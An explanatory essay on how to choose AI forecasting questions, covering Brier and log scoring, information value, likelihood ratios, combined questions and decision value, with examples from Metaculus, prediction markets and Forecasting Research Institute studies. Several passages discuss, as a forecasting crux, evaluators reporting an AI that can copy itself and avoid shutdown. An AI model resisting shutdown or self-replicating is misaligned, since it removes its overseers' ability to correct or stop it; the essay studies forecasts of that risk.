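# Choosing which AI forecasting questions to ask: informativeness and decision relevance

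## What it means to choose a forecasting question about AI

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with written rules for how and when the answer will be determined. Forecasters respond with probabilities. Once the outcome is known, whoever runs the question declares the official answer. Forecasters call this resolution. Websites, betting exchanges and research institutes now ask such questions about artificial intelligence (AI), including which company will lead, when machines will do most work as well as people, and how much harm AI may cause. Forecasters do not have time to answer every possible question, so somebody has to decide which ones to ask. Researchers have studied that decision far less than the forecasts themselves.

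The written rules are needed because everyday questions about the future rarely have answers that everyone would accept. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for entries to an annual contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. "Will Congress do a good job?" is no use to a forecaster, but anyone with a newspaper could settle whether Congress's approval rating is above 40% on 1 December 2026.

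### Probability, scoring and conditional forecasts

In forecasting, a probability is a degree of confidence between 0% and 100%. Someone who gives events a 70% probability expects about three in ten of them not to happen, so one surprise proves little about the forecaster. Calibration is therefore tested over many questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster could give every event the average frequency of its kind, but readers would learn nothing beyond those averages.

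Tournaments therefore also score each forecast against the outcome. The most common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest version, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that under such rules a forecaster's surest way to a good score is to report an honest best guess. Tournaments can score forecasts this way only after the questions resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists resolved forecasts among the things that forecasting of human-level AI still lacks, so nobody yet knows how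 well calibrated long-range forecasts of human-level AI are.

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming that another event happens. Karger and colleagues give two invented examples. In the first, a forecaster gives a 45% chance that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not, so learning whether AI reached that level would change the forecast a lot. In the second, the forecaster gives that growth a 15% chance whether or not the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series, so learning the result would not change the forecast.

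Most research on question choice starts from pairs like these. The target question is the larger and usually more distant one, and it is the one the forecaster ultimately cares about. Some studies call it the "ultimate question". An indicator question resolves earlier, and its answer should change the forecast on the target. Many forecasters call it a "crux".

### Who asks questions about AI

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation that runs an online forecasting platform for what it calls topics of global importance, with a standing category for AI. Its users enter probabilities and compete for leaderboard places rather than betting, though some contests carry prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, readers suggested every question in that year's contest, and the organisers divided $10,000 according to a snapshot of all forecasts standing on 17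 January. The previous year's contest drew more than 4,500 forecasters and had room for 33 questions to cover American politics, international events, AI and other subjects, so whoever chose them had to be very selective.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. A contract that pays one dollar and sells for 65 cents implies a chance of about 65%. Polymarket and Kalshi take real money. In November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance to a figure between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, with about $319,000 traded across all the brackets. Kalshi had contracts on which company would lead LiveBench, a coding leaderboard, at 10 a.m. on December 31, 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that in late August Kalshi traders priced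 Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35% and OpenAI slightly more. Part of the gap may come from the contract terms. All nine contracts would pay nothing if a company without its own contract finished first, and the panel gave that outcome a 9.5% chance.

Manifold uses play money and lets any user write a question, so the questions can be informal. In *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the author promised that if there was no clear result, the question would resolve to their own degree of belief that an existing AI could outperform the community. They also promised not to trade on the question.

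In a commissioned tournament, an outside organisation chooses the subject and the platform's users make the forecasts. In October 2025, Metaculus launched one on policy questions with RAND, an American policy research organisation, offering $10,000 in prizes. Expert panels are smaller and more deliberate. Researchers recruit specialists, often alongside superforecasters (generalists with top records of accuracy in earlier tournaments), and ask them all the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run several such panels on AI and produced much of the evidence on which questions are worth forecasting.

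### Choosing a question and wording it

A forecasting question can fail because its wording is imprecise or because nobody had a good reason to ask it, and these two problems need largely different remedies.

Methods for wording a forecasting question are better developed than methods for choosing one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual standard, which is that the thing to forecast should be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the work of meeting this standard "operationalization". Its example starts with the prompt "major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability is research into how AI models work on the inside. The question writer has to replace "major" with a test specific enough that nobody can later dispute the result.

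Markets can define a question so precisely that there is almost nothing left to argue about. For Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, the rules specified the web page, the column of the table, a display setting and the hour, noon Eastern time on 31 January 2026. If two companies tied, the one first in the alphabet would win. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* also require the market to wait for the website to come back if it is down.

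Choosing a question comes before wording it. The question of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series needs no better wording, since everyone will know who won. But it is worthless as a guide to the future of AI, and rewording it would not help.

In practice, choosing a question and writing its rules overlap, because a writer who tightens a question may end up with a different one. "Best AI model" became "highest score on a particular leaderboard", which ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The leaderboard reflects users' preferences and is not an absolute test of ability, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, notes. Definitions can also move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues compare two medians from one large survey of AI researchers, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task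 and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who means to ask about one but writes down the other has chosen the wrong question, even if its rules are clear.

### Three questions that pull apart

The leaderboard question is which company's model will top a public leaderboard at the end of the month. The best-known version uses Arena, the blind-voting site just described. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that on 13 October 2026 Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance for the end of that month, Anthropic 23%, and OpenAI less than 1%. In the rankings for the week of 16 to 22 November, Google held the first three places, and its top model led the nearest rival, from Meta, by 16 points, with both scoring around 1,500.

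In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a project in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI searched together for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the rest of the century (Jhrosenberg et al., 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report that an AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who had little patience with theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The others would be reassured if years of further progress passed without the ability appearing. METR says it watches for this ability because it would be hard to put any upper limit on the damage if AI systems with harmful aims could copy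 themselves and resist shutdown.

McCaslin and colleagues used a question about human extinction as the target in their interviews with AI experts. The question is whether the human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

The leaderboard question is the easiest to resolve, because anyone can look up the answer. The replication question is harder, because an evaluator has to run the tests and publish the results, and someone has to judge whether those results meet the description. The extinction question is the hardest, because it can't resolve as no until 2100, and if it resolved as yes, hardly anyone would be left to record the outcome or collect a prize.

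The two questions compare differently on uncertainty. In mid-October, sensible people could bet on either side of the leaderboard question. Many forecasters see extinction as less uncertain. The median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier FRI project, put it at 3%, although 13 of the 21 experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed gave more than 10%. A person can be fairly confident that something will not happen and still think it is the most important question on the list.

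A question's informativeness is how much its answer is expected to change a forecast on the target question, which researchers measure as information value. If the target is extinction, the replication question has comparatively high information value. The leaderboard question's is very probably low, because a gap of a few points in user preference between Google and Anthropic in one month seems unlikely to change anyone's view of the year 2100. The FRI project didn't test that exact question, but its participants found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though widely discussed, were weak cruxes.

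Decision relevance depends on who is deciding. A firm choosing a supplier might act on the leaderboard. A government or an AI company might respond to a finding about replication by holding back a model or demanding more tests. The final answer to a question about extinction would come too late to help anyone, though today's forecast of it may influence a good deal. An answer can also be very informative without changing any decision. One of the sceptics in the FRI project wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. News that raised the forecast from 1% to 25% would be very informative to that person but would not change the policy they favoured.

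### Why choice received little study

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast geopolitical events. The organisers supplied the questions. Researchers learned a lot from it about who forecasts well and how best to combine many people's forecasts, and later work stayed largely on those subjects. McCaslin and colleagues, who include Tetlock, a leader of the winning team, concede that earlier research looked almost exclusively at accuracy and put comparatively little effort into choosing what to forecast.

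Karger and colleagues attribute this partly to a preference for clean measures among the statisticians and economists who designed the tournaments. A forecast can be scored as soon as its question resolves, but there was no accepted way to score the quality of a question. The tournament format probably contributed too. Comparing forecasters fairly requires everyone to answer the same questions, so researchers treat the list as fixed and seldom experiment on it.

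Another difficulty was what Karger and colleagues call the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and questions that resolve quickly may have only a doubtful connection to anything important. Some critics dismissed the early tournaments as games of trivial pursuits. A milder criticism applies to popular questions on today's platforms. McCaslin and colleagues observe that these questions often matter more in their own right than as indicators of anything else, and that the platforms do not set out to find the most informative ones.

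Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts in 2020 what AI forecasting research should work on. How to make forecasts guide action ranked among the highest priorities, though only 12 people completed the ratings. Two years later, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists to comment on a draft list of questions. The comments improved the list, according to McCaslin and colleagues, but did not identify its most informative questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues published their results in March 2024, they knew of no earlier project that had applied numerical measures of question quality to AI forecasting, so they had little to compare their own best questions with.

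## Informativeness: how far an answer would change a larger forecast

Putting a number on a question's informativeness requires a measure of uncertainty, and most researchers use entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The term log₂(1/p) measures how surprising an outcome with probability p would be. An outcome with a 50% chance has one bit of surprise, and an outcome with a 25% chance has two. Entropy is the average surprise over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A forecast of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, a forecast of 10% has 0.469 bits, and a forecast of 1% has 0.081 bits. A forecast of 0% or 100% has zero entropy because it leaves no uncertainty.

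Information value is the entropy of the target now, minus the entropy the forecaster expects to be left with after learning the indicator's answer. If U stands for the target resolving yes and c for the indicator resolving yes, then

Information value = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))]

Here P(U|c) is the conditional forecast of the target if the indicator resolves yes, and P(U|not c) is the forecast if it resolves no. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) reports that statisticians have since used it widely to design experiments and build models. Recent forecasting studies call it "value of information", a term decision theorists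 already used for the gain from acting on an answer.

### Three indicators for one target

Suppose a forecaster gives the target a 10% chance, so there are 0.469 bits of uncertainty to remove, and is considering three indicators.

The even-odds indicator has a 50% chance of resolving yes. A yes would move the target's probability to 15%, and a no would move it to 5%. The target's entropy would be 0.610 bits after a yes and 0.286 bits after a no, which averages to 0.448 bits, so the indicator would reduce the entropy by 0.021 bits on average.

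The indicator with a 2% chance of happening would raise the probability of the target event from 10% to 60%. If it does not happen, that probability falls to just under 9%, because (0.10 − 0.02 × 0.60) / 0.98 is about 0.090. The indicator's information value is 0.023 bits.

The 0.5% indicator would also move the target to 60%, but it is only a quarter as likely. A "no" answer would leave the forecast almost unchanged at 9.7%, and the information value is 0.005 bits.

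A yes on the 2% indicator moves the forecast by 50 percentage points, ten times as far as a yes on the even-odds indicator, yet the two questions are worth about the same. If the dramatic event is four times rarer, at 0.5%, its question is worth about a quarter as much. Even if that event made the target certain, the question would be worth only 0.017 bits, still less than the even-odds indicator. A question about a very rare event almost always gets the answer everyone expected. Dramatic events come to mind easily when people look for warning signs, so a question writer should estimate how likely each one is before spending hours on its rules.

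### Two other ways to calculate it

The same quantity appears in the literature under two other names. One is mutual information, which measures how far two questions are from being independent. If the indicator's answer tells a forecaster nothing about the target, mutual information is zero. The other is expected Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a forecast that moves from p to a new value r, the divergence is

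KL = r × log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

If the even-odds indicator resolves yes, the divergence is 0.0177 bits, and if it resolves no, it is 0.0241 bits. The average is 0.0209 bits, which rounds to the 0.021 bits already found from entropy.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models write indicator questions, proves that the average fall in entropy always equals the average divergence. The two can still differ a lot for a single answer. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives an election candidate a 90% chance, then lowers it to 50% after a scandal breaks. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so by that measure the news had negative value, although the forecaster has clearly learned something. The divergence is a positive 0.737 bits. If p is the old forecast and r the new one, the fall in entropy minus the divergence is (r − p) × log₂(p/(1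 − p)). A forecaster whose forecasts are consistent expects r to equal p on average, so this difference averages to zero over the possible answers.

The divergence can also be read as an expected gain in forecasting score. Some tournaments use a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened. McCaslin and colleagues describe information value as the improvement in this score, on the target question, that a forecaster expects from learning the indicator's answer. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) derives the same equality from decision theory. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) adds that under logarithmic scoring, extra data can improve a forecast only as far as it raises mutual information. Charts and statistics about AI that are unrelated to the target will therefore not improve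 the achievable score, however many there are.

### Share of maximum

An indicator can't remove more uncertainty than the forecaster has about the target. A forecaster who gives the target a 10% chance can gain at most 0.469 bits. McCaslin and colleagues imagine someone who puts it at one in a million, which lowers the maximum to about 0.00002 bits. That person must also believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that would raise the forecast to 0.1%. Measured in bits, every question will look nearly uninformative to them, even one closely related to the target.

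This matters because people start from very different forecasts of AI catastrophe. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters' average forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%. A forecast of 16.8% has about 26 times the entropy of a forecast of 0.25%, so comparing the two groups in bits would mostly reflect their initial forecasts.

McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide information value by the entropy of the target, which gives the share of maximum. For the forecaster at 10%, the even-odds indicator has a share of 4.5%, the 2% indicator 4.8% and the 0.5% indicator 1.2%. A sceptic might put the target at 0.1% and see a 5% chance of an event that would raise it to 1%. Asking about that event is worth 0.0012 bits to the sceptic, about a seventeenth of what the even-odds indicator is worth to the forecaster at 10%, but it removes 10.5% of the sceptic's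 uncertainty, more than twice the even-odds indicator's share.

The share is a fair measure of what would change each person's mind, but it doesn't show that the sceptic's forecast would still be only 1% after the most alarming answer.

### Forecasts that do not fit together

All these calculations assume that a person's forecasts are consistent. The forecast of the target has to be the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer:

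P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the coherence rule: P(U) must be at least P(U|c) × P(c).

Forecasters can easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and a serious warning event a 10% chance, and says the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if the warning event happened. Each number may sound reasonable, but the last two imply a 2% chance that both happen, which is more than the 1% given to catastrophe overall. Psychologists have long known that people make the same mistake in simpler settings. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) cites an experiment in which 85% of subjects ranked a combination of two statements as more likely than one of them alone.

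McCaslin and colleagues built a check for this into their survey. When a respondent's numbers broke the rule, the software prompted them to revise. If the answers were still inconsistent at the end, the researchers contacted the respondent and asked again for a revision.

In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) sees inconsistency between forecasts as useful. In the essay's example, an expert puts the target at 10%, then considers an indicator and gives conditional forecasts that average to 13%. Thinking about the indicator helped the expert work out what they believed, and Molly's version of the formula counts the shift as evidence that the indicator is informative.

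As advice for interviewing experts this is sensible, but it can distort a ranking of questions. Suppose the expert had said 13% whether the indicator resolved yes or no. The answer would then tell the expert nothing, yet Molly's formula, which compares each conditional forecast with the original 10%, would credit the question with about 0.007 bits. That is more than the 0.5% indicator earns honestly. The entropy formula would give the same useless question minus 0.088 bits. It seems better to let people revise their starting forecast first and then calculate the value of the question. (Anyone reusing Molly's published code should also know that it takes logarithms to base 10 while labelling the result as bits, so its figures need multiplying by about 3.3.)

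### Rival measures

Measures other than information value can lead to different choices of question. The oldest is the likelihood ratio, which the statistician I. J. Good championed from 1950. It compares how probable an answer is if the target will happen with how probable it is if the target will not. The 2% indicator has a 12% chance of resolving yes if the target happens and a 0.9% chance if it does not, a ratio of 13.5. The 0.5% indicator has the same ratio but only a quarter of the information value. The ratio measures how strong the evidence would be if it came, but not how likely it is to come. Dai and colleagues give this omission as the reason earlier researchers on AI risk preferred information value.

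Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared the main ways to judge a question before anyone knows the answer. Each measure scores the possible answers and averages the scores, weighted by the answers' probabilities. One is the likelihood ratio, inverted where necessary so that it is at least 1. Others include the average absolute change in belief and the improvement in a person's chance of guessing the target correctly. The table applies these measures and the average squared change in belief to the three indicators, with probabilities written as decimals for the squared change.

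| Measure | Even-odds indicator | 2% indicator | 0.5% indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information value (bits) | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Average absolute change (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average likelihood ratio | 1.85 | 1.37 | 1.09 |
| Gain in chance of a correct guess (percentage points) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average squared change | 0.0025 | 0.0051 | 0.0013 |

The 2% indicator scores slightly higher on information value, but the even-odds indicator scores much higher on absolute change and the likelihood ratio. The even-odds indicator has no value under the correct-guess measure, because the best guess about the target is "no" whether its probability is 5%, 10% or 15%.

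The likelihood ratio has the most serious flaw. If one possible answer would rule out the target or make it certain, that answer's ratio is infinite, and so is the question's average, however unlikely the answer is. Nelson demonstrated this by recording about 500 people walking past on a university campus and asking which feature would best reveal a passer-by's gender. Asking about hair length led to a correct guess 93% of the time, compared with 59% for asking about a beard and 52% for asking about a skirt, which is barely better than a coin toss. But no woman in the sample had a beard and no man wore a skirt, so the beard and skirt questions were both infinitely useful as measured by the likelihood ratio.

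The same thing would happen with the question "Will AI cause human extinction by the end of 2027?" A yes would settle the question about 2100, so it would have a higher likelihood ratio than every realistic warning sign, even for someone who thought a yes almost impossible. Molly bans indicators whose rules overlap with the target's.

Nelson also asked students to rank four questions about imaginary creatures, chosen so that the measures gave different rankings. Of the 148 who gave usable answers, 32% exactly matched the ranking by information value and 27% exactly matched the ranking by absolute change. Nobody followed the likelihood ratio. This is evidence about intuition and can't show which measure is right, but it suggests that people can accept information value without much persuasion.

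Absolute change is the easiest measure to explain, but its total can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster at 50% will read a final report that settles the question and a leaked draft that, read first, would move the forecast to 75% or 25%. If the final report comes first, the forecast moves 50 points and the draft adds nothing. If the draft comes first, the forecast moves 25 points, and the final report then moves it another 37.5 points on average. The total is 62.5 points instead of 50, although the forecaster has read the same two documents.

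Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, turned this into a general test by asking which measures of information match the value of news in at least one possible decision. They proved that a measure qualifies only if it gives zero to news that leaves the forecast unchanged, is never negative, and has the same expected total whatever order the news arrives in. Absolute change fails the last condition. Kullback-Leibler divergence and squared change meet all three, and in the example squared change totals 0.25 whichever document arrives first.

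Each valid measure of information corresponds to its own measure of uncertainty. Divergence goes with entropy and the logarithmic score, while squared change goes with variance and the Brier score. An organiser who uses the Brier score to score forecasters could reasonably choose questions by squared change. In the table, the 2% indicator would then still rank first, but it would be worth twice as much as the even-odds indicator instead of 8% more.

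The choice matters most when the target is unlikely. For small moves, divergence is roughly proportional to the squared change divided by p × (1 − p), so the same move counts about nine times as much at 1% as at 10%. This weighting seems right for catastrophes, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% is large even though both are close to zero. But it also makes rankings for very unlikely targets depend on differences between small probabilities, which people find hard to judge.

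### Choosing a set of questions

Tournaments ask many questions at once, and the best set is not always the questions with the highest individual scores. The chain rule for mutual information gives the value of a set. The value of two questions together is the value of the first, plus what the second adds once the first answer is known:

I(U; c₁ and c₂) = I(U; c₁) + I(U; c₂, given c₁)

*Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models ask questions, uses the rule to limit how much information any series of questions can provide. A yes-or-no question can provide at most one bit, and a question with four possible answers at most two. Real indicators provide far less. A forecaster would need more than 20 questions as informative as the even-odds indicator, with no overlap between them, to remove the 0.469 bits of uncertainty in a 10% target.

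Questions often overlap because several writers may pick up the same news. For example, someone might add a near-copy of the even-odds indicator, perhaps with a slightly different threshold, that resolves the same way as the original 95% of the time. If the mismatches are unrelated to the target, the copy provides 0.017 bits alone and would rank high on a list, but it adds nothing once the original's answer is known. An organiser who added the separate scores would count 0.038 bits for a pair that provides 0.021.

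Two questions can also be informative together even if neither is informative alone. Suppose two rival states each have an independent 50% chance of building a decisive AI weapon, and war has a 20% chance if exactly one succeeds and no chance otherwise. The chance of war is 10%. Learning whether one particular state has succeeded leaves the forecast at 10%, because the other is still equally likely to succeed or fail. Each question is therefore worth zero bits alone, but the two together are worth 0.108 bits, or 23% of the maximum. A search that assessed questions one at a time would reject both.

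This is a reason to write combined questions. A single question on whether exactly one state will have the weapon would capture all 0.108 bits. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions are combinations of this general kind. Of the 25 questions about AI alignment from their expert interviews, 10 combined different themes, eight with AND and two with OR. Their experts and question writers never used "exactly one of these", the form that helps most in the two-state example.

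AND works well when two conditions are dangerous mainly in combination. Suppose heavy investment in AI and weak safety work each have an independent 50% chance, and the target event has a 31% chance if both occur and a 3% chance otherwise. The overall forecast is again 10%. A question about either condition alone scores 0.043 bits, while a question about whether both occur scores 0.100, more than the two separate scores added together (0.086). OR is more useful when any one of several events would be a strong warning, but each could easily fail to occur.

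McCaslin and colleagues also say that combining a valuable question with another that contains independent information can usually improve it at least slightly. Whether it does depends on how the two are joined. Joining the even-odds indicator to an irrelevant coin toss with AND would reduce its value from 0.021 bits to 0.006, because a no could then mean only that the coin came up tails. A combined question can never reveal more than the separate answers would, since it has only one yes-or-no answer. Its advantages are that forecasters answer one question instead of two, and that people can interpret the result without knowing in advance how the parts interact.

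Nelson points out that planning the best series of questions requires knowing how the answers depend on one another, and that picking the best next question each time can take more questions overall than planning the series in advance. The work of estimating this dependence grows quickly as questions are added. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. To combine four of their best questions, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters for the probability of each combination and a forecast conditional on it.

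A question may also inform several targets. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) uses a version of Lindley's measure that counts how much an answer is expected to reveal about all the other questions on a list. By that standard, an indicator that modestly changes forecasts of AI's economic growth, military use and safety could be a better choice than the strongest indicator for any one of them.

### Whose information, and what kind

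Information value depends on the person or group as much as on the question. McCaslin and colleagues found that for every question they tested, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. *Leveraged Learning* shows that even people who agree on the probability of every event may value a question differently, because they disagree about which events tend to occur together. Molly imagines a forecaster who sees "institutional competence" as one thing and therefore treats two questions about how governments handle different crises as nearly duplicates. Another forecaster thinks each government's response depends on its own circumstances, and so needs both answers.

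The measure is subjective, but I think it can still guide a public list of questions. Anyone who publishes a score should at least state whose beliefs produced it. It is also useful to know when two groups value a question very differently. A separate measure, the value of discrimination, estimates whether the answer would bring their views closer together.

The scores also depend on the accuracy of the forecasts used to calculate them. Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance, yet that difference moves a question from the top of the table to the bottom. Overconfidence is a bigger problem, because a forecaster who is wrongly sure that an event will never happen will give a question about it an information value of zero, even though they could learn more from its answer than from any other.

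Information value also doesn't measure causation. A falling barometer is informative about a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. McCaslin and colleagues let their experts name indicators that merely accompany the target, and did not ask which ones would cause it. That is acceptable for forecasting, but it becomes a problem when a government treats an informative indicator as something to control. If a law stopped evaluators from publishing findings that an AI model can copy itself, a question about such reports would probably resolve no, but the danger would be unchanged. The question would also become much less informative, because a no would no longer be reassuring.

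A harder objection is that people may not change their minds in the way they predict. Conditional forecasts require people to imagine an event, and *Failures of Contingent Thinking* argues that people often miss what a hypothetical event would imply. In its model, actually learning that some possibilities are ruled out always improves this reasoning. After a real event, a forecaster may therefore see implications they missed when they imagined it, and make a different forecast from the one they gave in advance.

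People also react to news that should not change their beliefs. In the experiment reported in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants revised their beliefs after 63.6% of the signals that carried no information about the question when the task involved drawing from an urn, and after 76.3% when the researchers presented it as a story. News about AI usually comes as a story, so a large change in people's forecasts after an event doesn't prove that the event was informative.

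Checking how informative a single question is remains difficult even after it resolves, because only one of its two answers happens. If an indicator resolves no, nobody learns whether a yes would have moved the forecaster to 60%. Dai and colleagues avoid this by averaging market price movements over many questions, though other news arriving at the same time can also move those prices. McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to their forecasters once the questions for 2030 begin to resolve, to see whether the forecasters change their extinction forecasts as they said they would.

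## Decision relevance: whether an answer would change what someone does

An informative answer may still leave everybody doing what they would have done anyway. Decision theorists therefore value information by how much it improves a person's choice. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966. The decision value of an answer is the result a person can expect if they choose after learning it, minus the result they can expect if they choose without it. If they would make the same choice whatever the answer, its decision value is zero.

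Meteorologists considered decision relevance early, because their forecasts have obvious users. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from bad weather. That person should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, because the expected loss is then larger than the cost. They quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing decisions.

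### A regulator's choice

Suppose a regulator can pay 10, perhaps in millions of dollars, for a safeguard that is certain to prevent a loss of 100. The regulator wants the lowest expected cost, so it should buy the safeguard if the probability of the loss is above 10% and accept the risk if it is below. When the probability is p, the lowest expected cost is

K(p) = the smaller of 10 and 100 × p

The target U is the loss, assuming the regulator does nothing, and c is an indicator resolving yes. Then

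Decision value = K(P(U)) − [P(c) × K(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × K(P(U|not c))]

This is the formula for information value with the regulator's expected cost in place of entropy.

If the regulator puts the probability of the loss at 15%, it will buy the safeguard for 10. An indicator with even odds of yes or no would move that forecast to 25% after a yes and 5% after a no. The regulator would still buy the safeguard after a yes, but after a no it would skip it and accept an expected loss of 5. Knowing the answer would therefore lower the average cost from 10 to 7.5, which makes the answer worth 2.5.

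A regulator that starts at 40% might have an indicator that is equally likely to move its forecast to 55% or 25%. This answer carries slightly more information, 0.069 bits against 0.061. But both forecasts are far above 10%, so the regulator would buy the safeguard either way, and the answer has no value for this decision.

If the regulator puts the chance of the loss at 15%, an answer that settled whether it would happen would be worth 8.5. That answer would be worth the most, 9, at exactly 10%, and only 5 at 50%, where entropy is highest. Information helps most when the regulator is unsure what to do, even if it is fairly sure the loss won't happen.

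*Information Systems in Management Science* credits Andrew Vazsonyi with showing in 1979 that the value of information need not follow the amount of uncertainty it removes. It also warns that the concept is straightforward to define but extremely hard to apply to real business decisions. A full calculation needs many numbers, but finding the threshold takes only the ratio of cost to loss, and a rough ratio is often enough to reject a question. In the regulator's case, a rough estimate of costs is enough to show that 25% and 55% lead to the same choice.

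### Learning the answer and getting a forecast of it

The 2.5 is the value of knowing how the indicator resolved. Before it resolves, a forecasting platform can only give a probability that it will resolve yes, which is usually worth much less.

Suppose the regulator that puts the chance of the loss at 15% asks forecasters about its indicator. Their work will move the indicator's probability from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. If they report 80%, the chance of the loss rises to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5%, or 21%, and the regulator buys the safeguard as planned. If they report 20%, the chance of the loss falls to 9%, so the regulator saves the 10 it would have spent on the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of 9. It gains 1 half the time, so the forecast is worth 0.5, a fifth of what knowing the answer would be worth.

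| What the regulator learns | Probability of loss afterwards | Information value (bits) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, starting from 15% | 25% or 5% | 0.061 | 2.5 |
| A forecast of 80% or 20%, starting from 15% | 21% or 9% | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| A forecast of 70% or 30%, starting from 15% | 19% or 11% | 0.009 | 0 |
| The answer, starting from 40% | 55% or 25% | 0.069 | 0 |

If the forecasters were slightly less skilful and could move the indicator's probability only to 70% or 30%, their forecast would still give the regulator true and relevant information. But it would be worth nothing, because the risk would stay above 10% in both cases.

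Some questions are therefore better monitored than forecast, although a forecast comes sooner. If the regulator would lose more than 2 by waiting for the indicator to resolve, perhaps because the loss could happen in the meantime, the forecast is the better choice even though it is worth only 0.5. If the regulator would lose little by waiting, it should spend its money on making sure somebody checks the answer promptly.

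For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test on OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already reached it by April 2025. Anyone who relied on that forecast would have been wrong by at least five years about something they could have found out by running the test.

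In the other study, the forecasters expected too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16% for the AI group, and virologists were furthest off at 40%.

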